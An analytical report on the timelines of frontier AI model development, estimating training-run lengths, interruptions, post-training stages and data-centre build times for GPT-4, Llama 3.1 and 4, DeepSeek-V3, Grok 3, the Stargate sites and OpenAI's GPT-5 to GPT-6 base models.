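The cluster also ran work outside the main run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, once experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning are included. If that range holds for GPT-4, the extra work would have kept all 25,000 chips busy for between three weeks and nine months. The range is wide because the evidence comes mainly from GPT-3, two other models and Meta's computing infrastructure.

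### Did safety work hold back the release?

Some evidence supports reading GPT-4's schedule as OpenAI holding back a powerful model for half a year to make it safe. OpenAI found that the base model did as well as the fine-tuned one on multiple-choice exams, so GPT-4 already had much of its ability in August 2022. OpenAI also says it spent six months on safety work partly because it worried that releasing GPT-4 would make other developers rush and lower their safety standards.

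OpenAI recruited forecasters to study that risk, and they predicted that delaying GPT-4 "by a further six months" would reduce it. OpenAI doesn't say when they made the forecast. The March release may already have included some or all of that delay if they made it in the autumn of 2022, but not if they made it shortly before the launch.

The other reading is that post-training and product work needed most of the time anyway. A base model that does well on exams is still a poor product. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's base model needed careful prompting even to get it to answer a question. The version OpenAI released didn't exist in August. OpenAI was still adding capabilities after outside testers had started work, and it was still short of computing capacity in March.

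The second reading probably explains more of the seven months, because OpenAI was still changing the model for much of that period rather than holding back a finished one. But safety work may have added to the time. The early version that red-teamers used could already follow instructions, and a less cautious company might have released it despite its tendency to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI hasn't published when that version was ready or whether it could have served it to customers, so it is unclear how much earlier such a release could have come.

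The only detailed account of the seven months between GPT-4's training and release comes from OpenAI, which benefits from describing ordinary product development as safety work. Later models did not always need that long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four months after its knowledge cutoff, so any testing after the cutoff took less than seven months.

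## Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4: a documented run and a delayed flagship

Meta has published much more about how it trained Llama 3.1 405B than OpenAI has about GPT-4. Pretraining took about 11 to 13 weeks. The run stopped roughly every three hours, but the interruptions took up less than a tenth of the time in total. Meta later trained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and never released it. A year passed between the first Llama 4 models and Meta's next generation, and pretraining the new model took less than half of that year.

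### Data and scaling experiments

Meta pretrained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's engineers wrote their own software to extract text from web pages, then removed duplicate pages, documents and lines. They used Llama 2 to judge whether sample pages met their quality requirements, and trained much smaller models on those judgements to score the rest with less compute. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% text in languages other than English.

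To choose the model's size, Meta trained small models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP each. For each amount of compute *C*, it found the model size that gave the lowest error. It then fitted a curve to the number of training tokens those best models had used:

$$N^{*}(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.53$$

For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta chose. The largest of these experiments used 3,800 times less compute than the final run. At the speed per chip that Meta later reached, 1,000 chips could complete an experiment of that size in about seven hours, so Meta didn't need the full cluster for this work.

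Meta kept changing the data after pretraining began. It raised the share of mathematics and non-English text, used less data from sources it had come to consider poor, and added newer web pages to move the knowledge cutoff forward. Pretraining could therefore start before Meta had collected all the data.

### Two estimates of the run's length

Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs for the run, out of a cluster of about 24,000. There are two ways to calculate how long it took. The first uses the model card for the whole family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model:

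$$\frac{30.84 \times 10^{6}}{16{,}384} \approx 1{,}882\ \text{hours} \approx 78\ \text{days}$$

The second uses the run's total compute and the speed Meta reported, about 400 teraFLOP (4 × 10¹⁴ operations) per second per chip:

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{16{,}384 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 67\ \text{days}$$

The 67-day estimate is based on every chip running at full speed without stopping, while the GPU-hours include time when the chips were occupied but made no progress. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. At exactly 90%, the run would take 75 days instead of 67.

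A later stage on longer texts could explain the rest. The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches the 15.6 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, so it appears to leave out the roughly 800 billion tokens that Meta used to teach the model to handle long texts. Those tokens would add about four days and bring the total to 79 days. That total agrees with the card's GPU-hours partly by luck, because Meta gives only a lower bound for useful time, and the GPU-hours may also include some post-training.

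The run may have taken longer than 78 days. Meta did part of pretraining on 8,192 chips, where the same number of GPU-hours takes twice as many days as on 16,384, and doesn't say how long that part lasted. Epoch AI lists the run at 89 days without showing how it got the figure. Three weeks on 8,192 chips followed by 68 days on 16,384 would match both the 89 days and the GPU-hours on the model card. The 78-day and 89-day figures are both inferred, since Meta published neither a start date nor an end date.

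The same GPU-hours would have taken 52 days on all 24,576 chips in the cluster, 26 days fewer than on 16,384. The real saving would have been smaller, because larger runs use each chip less efficiently. Utilization had already fallen from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. The network was also much slower between the cluster's eight groups of 3,072 chips than within them.

### Interruptions

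Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours.

| Cause | Unplanned interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
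| Other | 30 | 7% |

Meta's paper puts the GPU share at 58.7%, but the counts it lists add up to 64%. The GPU failures include six cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error.

All the GPUs train one model in step, so a single failed GPU can stop the whole job. Meta reduced the time lost to each stop by saving the model often, restarting faster and automating most of the diagnosis. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. If more than 90% of that period was spent on useful training, the 466 interruptions took up less than 5.4 days in total, or under 17 minutes each on average.

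Reflection lost a much larger share of its time on Beam, although it used fewer than half as many chips, partly because its restarts took longer. Restart speed matters at least as much as how often the hardware fails.

Some problems slowed the Llama run without stopping it. A single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others, so Meta built tools to find the GPUs that were likely causing delays. Midday heat also changed the chips' speed by 1 to 2%.

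For the 405B model, perfect reliability would have saved at most about eight days. Meta reported a higher share of useful time, more than 95%, in its launch announcement for the first Llama 3 models. At that rate, the saving would be at most about four days.

### From long texts to release

Meta increased the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six steps. It moved to the next step only when the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could reliably find a fact hidden in a text of the new length. Meta left this until late in pretraining because one part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The extra computation probably made this stage somewhat longer than the four days estimated above.

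In the last part of pretraining, called annealing, Meta gradually reduced the size of each update to zero while using more high-quality data. It then averaged several saved copies of the model to produce the final base model. The paper says annealing used 40 million tokens, but that is only two or three training steps and would have taken less than a minute. The figure is probably a misprint for 40 billion, the amount Meta used when it tested small datasets by annealing the 8B model. Even 40 billion tokens would have taken well under a day.

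Post-training took six rounds. In each round, people compared answers from Meta's latest models, and Meta trained a reward model to predict their preferences. The language model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers. Meta finished each round with direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta also tried reinforcement learning but found it needed more compute and gave worse results.

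Each round used models from the previous round to generate new answers for people to judge, so the rounds had to run one after another. More chips would not have made the annotators work faster.

Meta gives no dates for the rounds, but an earlier announcement limits how long they could have taken. When Meta (2024) launched the 8B and 70B models on April 18, it said that its largest models were "still training", and it released the 405B model 96 days later. If the company meant pretraining, everything after pretraining took at most 96 days, less than half the time OpenAI spent between training GPT-4 and releasing it. In that case, the run of up to 89 days also can't have started before late January, unless it had a long break.

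Meta had less to work out at this stage than OpenAI had with GPT-4. It had already post-trained the two smaller models, and Thomas Scialom had led post-training for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, according to the podcast Latent Space. By April, Meta was testing an early saved copy of the largest model, so it may have started some post-training before pretraining ended.

Meta didn't have to finish the 405B run before training the smaller models, because they ran on separate hardware with a different kind of network. The 70B model took 7 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the 405B's total. Meta later used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so it released two versions of them just over three months apart.

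### DeepSeek-V3 and the growth of reinforcement learning

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar account of a much smaller run in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the approximation used above for Beam.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
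|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100 | 2,048 H800 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Days on all those chips | 78 | 54 |
| Average speed per chip | 342 teraFLOP per second | 343 teraFLOP per second |

The Llama run used about 12 times as much compute on eight times as many chips. The average speed per chip was almost the same, so the run took only 1.4 times as long.

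DeepSeek's 54 days may leave out time lost to failures. The company reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which over 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its total of 2.664 million. It may therefore have calculated the total from a typical speed instead of measuring the whole period. It also says pretraining took less than two months, so any missing time was at most about a week.

Training the model on longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, or 2.4 days on the whole cluster. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.2% of the pretraining figure. The whole cluster could complete that in two and a half hours.

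This understates the work that went into post-training. DeepSeek used a separate model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, but the total covers only V3's official training, not R1 or any of DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. GPU-hours also don't measure the time people spent preparing and checking the training examples.

Both accounts describe how developers trained models in 2024. By 2026, this had changed at Reflection, where reinforcement learning for Beam took more chip time than pretraining. Beam's pretraining compute was almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's. Comparing the two exaggerates the change because DeepSeek didn't count the compute for R1, but post-training was clearly no longer a small addition to pretraining.

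The largest companies seem to have moved in the same direction. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the estimated share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, while the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, and its estimates for the later quarters are less certain. Total compute is also growing, so the 7% may still allow a larger pretraining run than the 67% did.

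A stage can also take longer without using more of the budget. Lambert includes Microsoft AI data on a million attempts its models made at training tasks in one day. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes for software engineering. More chips let a developer run more attempts at once, but they don't make a 93-minute attempt finish sooner.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

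Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Their knowledge cutoff is August 2024, so at least some of the data collection ended within six weeks of Llama 3.1's release. Meta had probably begun collecting data for the new generation before it finished the old one.

The largest Llama 4 model was Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, of which it used 288 billion for each token. *llama 4*, an online set of notes on the models, says that Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 GPUs. That comes to at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third more than Llama 3.1 405B. With the same average speed per chip as the earlier run:

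$$\frac{5.2 \times 10^{25}}{32{,}000 \times 3.42 \times 10^{14}} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 55\ \text{days}$$

This duration is inferred, and the run would have taken longer if Meta had more trouble with the larger cluster. But a run of about two months would not by itself have kept the model from customers for a year. According to one commentator, Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly, even though the company had claimed that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Meta had more detailed test results than outsiders did. Whatever the reason, Meta didn't release the model even though it had enough chips to train it.

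Meta also changed both the architecture and the post-training between Llama 3 and Llama 4. Llama 3 used all its parameters for every token, because Meta expected this to make training more stable than a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. Meta had also kept Llama 3's post-training simple. For Llama 4, it adopted a mixture of experts and, in its words, "revamped" post-training. DeepSeek-V3 was a successful mixture of experts, so the design alone is unlikely to explain Behemoth's problems. But because Meta made both changes at once, it is hard to tell from outside which caused more trouble.

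### The year before Muse Spark

Meta then rebuilt much of its AI team. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers by August 2025 and started work on a model codenamed Avocado. In October, it laid off 600 researchers from its older AI units. The new team had finished pretraining by the end of December. The newsletter presents Muse Spark, which Meta announced on April 8, 2026, as the result of this work.

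The ranges below allow for Avocado's start on any day in August.

| Period | Days | Share of the year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4's release to the start of work on Avocado | 118–148 | 32–40% | reported |
| Start of work to the end of pretraining | 122–152 | 33–41% | reported |
| End of pretraining to Muse Spark's release | 98 | 27% | reported |

The new team spent only part of the second period on pretraining, because it also had to prepare data and test its methods. If the run took 78 to 89 days, as Llama 3.1's did, it took up 21 to 24% of the year, and building the team and preparing for the run took about half of the year. These shares are rough estimates, because Avocado's run could have been much shorter or longer and Meta may have started work slightly before August.

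Meta may have continued to work on Behemoth during the first four months, and the new team may have reused software, data and chips from earlier projects. Such reuse would help explain how the team finished pretraining within five months of starting. But if Meta had already had the Avocado team and its plans in place when Llama 4 came out, it could probably have released Muse Spark about four months earlier. Halving a three-month pretraining run would have saved only about six weeks.

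The time Meta spent rebuilding its team is harder to separate from the time it spent changing its training method. Lambert describes DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as the point when large-scale reinforcement learning became central to post-training. Meta had avoided that approach for Llama 3 and released Llama 4 less than three months after R1. Even with the same people, Meta would have needed time to change how it trained models. It recruited new researchers and laid off others, which suggests that its leaders thought the old organisation was part of the problem, but doesn't show that they were right.

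The final three months included a delay over the model's quality. In mid-March, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado's March release because the model did worse than models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Muse Spark came out one to six weeks late, depending on which day in March Meta had intended. Pretraining had finished more than two months before the delay became public, so a faster pretraining run would have helped mainly by giving Meta more time to improve the model afterwards.

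## Grok 3 and the Colossus cluster: time spent building the computer

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, had to build a computer before it could train Grok 3, much as Meta had to rebuild a team before it could train Muse Spark. xAI started work on the Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in spring 2024 and launched Grok 3 about ten months later. Getting the first 100,000 GPUs running took 44% of that time, about as long as pretraining on them.

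### From an empty factory to Grok 3

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company built Colossus in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92. The 122-day claim is fairly well supported. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Musk's post of September 2, 2024, which says xAI had brought 100,000 H100 GPUs online that weekend. Counting back 122 days from the post gives a start date of May 3. A report from the investor BOND counts from August 30, when Colossus ran its first job across four data halls, which puts the start on April 30. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a record compiled from satellite images, filings and company statements, dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to April 24, 131 days before September 2.

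The 92 days are harder to date. The same xAI page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale in February 2025, 62 more than 122 and 92 together. Epoch AI doesn't count the second 100,000 GPUs as online until February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. Perhaps xAI started the expansion late, or the 92 days cover only part of the work.

Musk later announced that pretraining was complete and had used ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, Junge's notes on the launch livestream, puts the end of pretraining in early January. The table represents early January as January 1 to 10 and uses February 17 as the launch date.

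| Period | Days | Share of the 299 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to announced start of training (April 24 to July 22, 2024) | 89 | 30% | inferred from images and Musk's post |
| Training on a partly built cluster (to September 2) | 42 | 14% | inferred from Musk's posts |
| First 100,000 GPUs online to the end of pretraining (to early January 2025) | 121–130 | 40–43% | reported |
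| End of pretraining to launch (to February 17) | 38–47 | 13–16% | reported |

The July date comes from a post by Musk, quoted by Digital Trends, saying that training had started in Memphis on 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that only about 25,000 were running almost three weeks later, so little of the training compute can date from July. If the run that started in July became Grok 3, pretraining lasted 163 to 172 days. According to Lockwood, Nvidia says that training started 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. If training started on July 22, xAI spent about 70 days preparing the building and its power supply, 19 getting the first chips to work, and 42 adding the rest.

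xAI seems to have used the chips as soon as it could, which makes the build a binding stage. Training on the hardware it already had would have been far slower. It had trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 H100s, and at the same speed per chip, 121 to 130 days of work for 100,000 GPUs would have taken those 15,000 more than two years.

In July 2024, Musk expected three to four months of training, then fine-tuning and bug fixing, and a release by December, Dataconomy (2024) reported. Training finished six to eleven weeks later than he expected. The six weeks between the announced start and the arrival of the full cluster could account for much of the delay.

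The last stage was short compared with the 195 to 225 days OpenAI spent on GPT-4 after training. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes the release as an early preview, refined by large-scale reinforcement learning, and Junge's notes mention daily improvements, so xAI was still working on the model when it was released. The second 100,000 GPUs may have helped with this stage, but they came too late for most of pretraining. Even if xAI had them by early December, as 92 days from the first launch would imply, they could have contributed to pretraining for only about five weeks.

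### Why the build was fast

xAI didn't have to put up a building. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the share-offering document of the company that bought xAI in February 2026, sets the 122 days against an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. That isn't a like-for-like comparison, since Colossus started with a finished shell.

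xAI also didn't wait for the electricity grid. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, dates the power-up to September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. The city's utility expected the site to draw as much as 150 megawatts. Colossus was receiving that much from the grid by May 2025, when its substation went online, as BigDATAwire (2025) reported. This was about eight months after the first 100,000 GPUs started work and almost three months after Grok 3's launch. The permit for gas turbines that Epoch AI lists among its sources is from July 2025, and an environmental law group appealed against it.

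xAI got its chips quickly partly because, according to Hetzner, it took GPUs that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies. A new developer without such a supply would have had to wait its turn for chips.

xAI says it had been told that the cluster would take 24 months. If it had, and the later stages had taken as long as they did, Grok 3 would have come out around October 2026, with construction filling 81% of the development time.

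### What a larger site needs

A developer starting on open land also has to clear it and put up the buildings before fitting them out. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing a roof and starting operation, for interior work, racks and networking. It allows longer if power or cooling isn't ready. For a site in Shackelford County, Texas, it adds six months after each building's completion. In Epoch AI's data-centre records, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

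OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, a $500 billion construction programme with the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists these milestones. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 GPU.

| Date | Milestone | H100-equivalents | Months since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 operational | 127,000 | 16 |
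| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 operational | 255,000 | 19 |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 operational (estimate) | 509,000 | 24 |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle says it has delivered six of eight buildings | 764,000 | 27 |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 operational (estimate) | 1,019,000 | 29 |

Abilene had a head start on power too. A 200-megawatt substation built in 2022 and expanded in 2024 was enough for the first two buildings. The 1-gigawatt substation for the larger campus was still unfinished when Building 1 opened. The builders also installed gas turbines on site.

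Most of the dates are accurate only to within weeks or months, because satellite images show finished buildings more clearly than working chips. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. A few days later, a post by Oracle implied that only two were. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it then changed its dates for buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and for the last two from July to November. Build times also depend on the starting point. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts from September 2024, when the first walls went up, and gives 12 months for the first two buildings, while Epoch AI's dates give 16 months for the first and 19 for the second.

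Later Stargate sites look slower. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five that began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, all projected to finish in the last quarter of 2028, about three years later. At least three of the seven Stargate sites use on-site gas to avoid the long wait for a grid connection, which probably saves time but costs more. Epoch AI also lists financing, equipment supply and local opposition as risks. Lordstown, Ohio, which hosts one of the sites, has banned future data centres.

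xAI repeated its approach at Colossus 2, also in Memphis, and was again much faster. It used an existing warehouse and put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing to February 28, 2025, the first large cluster to October 19, and 1.1 million H100-equivalents to June 15, 2026. That is under 16 months to a capacity slightly larger than Abilene's after 29. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, but Epoch AI's dates give 233, so SpaceX must be counting from a later point than the first work on the site.

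### Does compute supply space the generations?

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that developers could not build fast enough to repeat the hundredfold jumps of the early GPT models every two years. If runs stay the same length and use the same share of a developer's chips, capacity has to grow each year by a factor of

$$g = 100^{1/n}$$

where *n* is the number of years between generations. A two-year interval requires tenfold growth every year, which You called unrealistic. A three-year interval requires 4.6-fold growth, which he thought might be feasible.

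Growth at the largest sites has been slower than either. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 23 months and a hundredfold increase almost four years. Epoch AI projects that the largest site at the start of 2028 will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, 37 times as many as the first Colossus cluster had 40 months earlier. A developer could reach a hundredfold increase sooner by connecting several sites, but training across them is less efficient.

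A developer also can't give all its chips to one run. One estimate is that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use around half of them for three months. The run-length formula gives a similar length of 117 days for 250,000 H100s at 40% utilization. An estimated 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users. Doing the run while serving them would have left only about 30,000 GPUs for all experiments, post-training and work on the next model, so a very large run can slow the development of the model that follows it.

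This helps explain why OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it. Developers had also found that improving reasoning after pretraining gave similar gains for much less compute, so a company with plenty of chips might have made the same choice.

The argument also concerns jumps in scale, and developers can release new generations without increasing scale that much. Construction runs alongside training. OpenAI released eight numbered versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, between the first land clearing at Abilene and the opening of its last buildings. xAI released a beta of Grok 2 in August 2024 while it was still filling Colossus with chips, so Grok 3 followed six months later even though it took ten months to develop. And because sites open in stages, a developer can start using the first building long before the last one is finished.

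One cluster can also train several models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 (Booth, TIME, 2025), only five months after Grok 3 and three months before the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online. xAI therefore probably trained Grok 4 on an enlarged Colossus 1.

Chip designs stay useful for longer than the interval between model generations. Epoch AI measured the time from a design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the five designs counted from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each chip design of that era. With generations about a year apart, a design could serve for three or four of them. The 3.9-year median slightly overstates how long developers train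 on a design, because models come out weeks or months after training ends. It also describes designs rather than individual chips, so a developer may have trained the later models on newly bought chips of the same type.

xAI's own recent history suggests that more compute doesn't by itself bring the next generation sooner. By mid-June 2026 Colossus 2 had about eleven times the capacity with which Colossus started, yet in May SpaceX was still training Grok 5 there. That month it agreed to rent out capacity at both sites to Anthropic, including all of Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month, according to the passage of its filing that Willison (2026) quotes and Epoch AI's record of the site. SpaceX may simply have valued the income more than a faster Grok 5. But a company whose next model was waiting mainly for chips would have had good reason to keep them.

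## OpenAI from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2: when new base models arrived

OpenAI's version numbers and base models have changed at different times. The company presented GPT-5 as a new generation in August 2025, but by its own measurements pretraining had barely improved on GPT-4. The large improvements came in 2026, and some of them reached customers in point releases.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

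OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about 23 months after GPT-4. It was a bet on larger-scale pretraining, and Transformer reported that many people found the result disappointing. Since the previous autumn, the press had been reporting that AI companies were getting too little from bigger pretraining runs. Josh You of Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and he called this a disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

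GPT-5 followed six months later with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Transformer estimates that a GPT-5 in line with the earlier jumps would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 47 times the leaked figure for GPT-4, so a full hundredfold jump would have needed twice as much again. You reckoned that an H100 does about three times the work of the A100s that trained GPT-4. To repeat GPT-4's 90 to 100 days with a hundred times the compute, OpenAI would have needed:

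$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 100}{3} \approx 830{,}000\ \text{H100s}$$

The larger run would have taken at least five months even if all of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs had been H100s and had been used for nothing else. The run of 10²⁷ FLOP was more realistic, but it would still have used around half of those GPUs for three months.

OpenAI had other uses for those chips. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and serving users. In 2025, post-training improved models more than pretraining did for the same compute. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning models o1 (2024) and o3 (2025), which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was still useful, but that the easier gains in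 reasoning would come first.

Transformer also argues that OpenAI could have waited another year for a scaled-up GPT-5 but was under intense market pressure to release something better. Another year would have made the interval after GPT-4 about 41 months instead of 29. On this account, OpenAI chose a training run to fit a rough release date. The account was inferred from outside the company, but it is consistent with the chip numbers.

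A larger run would also have been risky. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a developer needs to confirm with experiments that its algorithm is right before committing to a long, expensive run.

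Late in 2025, researchers at Epoch AI still expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, partly because post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Josh You didn't expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. OpenAI later published evidence that its pretraining had picked up again, but the evidence doesn't show how much compute it used.

### How OpenAI measures its base models

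On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It contains a plot of how well the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict text they weren't trained on. AI companies usually keep such numbers secret.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

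$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and *L* is about 1.03. Most of that comes from the third token, which had the lowest probability. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

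Pachocki calls pretraining "training a compressor", because a good predictor can also store text in less space. A suitable coding method needs about *L*/ln 2 bits per token, where *L* is the loss in nats per token. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces the space needed for a million tokens from about 1.43 million bits to 1.10 million, or by 23%.

OpenAI's main test text is its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on this measurement most when judging pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their other abilities.

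Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, soon announced that the company's MAI-2 Base had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. He said this was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces the statement. The table converts the known values into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each model assigns to the correct next token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
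|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base, close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

*OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, reports that the fall below 0.8 came with the GPT-6 models. This fits Suleyman's comparison, in which the last model before GPT-6 is slightly above that level. The plot ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model that scores even better.

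### Almost three years flat, then a steep fall

In Mowshowitz's reading of the plot, scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 1,003 days apart. They began to improve with GPT-5.3. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to score below 0.8, 266 days after GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 scored around 0.9, OpenAI's scores improved more in those nine months than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

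OpenAI's products improved a great deal during the flat period. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, o1-mini, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro took the lead in turn. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, so by February 2025 OpenAI already had a base model about as good, on this measure, as one it released 14 months later. For most of that time it sold models with weaker bases. The flat stretch therefore reflects which base models OpenAI chose to build products on more than what it could pretrain. The likely reason is that a larger model costs more per token, and both reinforcement learning and serving ChatGPT's users require an enormous number of tokens.

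Raschka argues that pretraining never plateaued and that people simply paid more attention to reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 scores support this view, but the earlier scores fit it only if GPT-4.5, rather than GPT-5, represents what pretraining could do in 2025.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. It says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, similarly credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

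Neither account separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute in place of dates, which would show whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute or used more of it. If it used more, its training runs had to become longer or its clusters larger. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous member of the evaluation group METR, thinks more efficient use of compute explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a developer could introduce a much better base model without a longer run.

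### What could distort the scores

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides text. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and changed to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary, so it can cover some text with fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the plot may not correct for this change.

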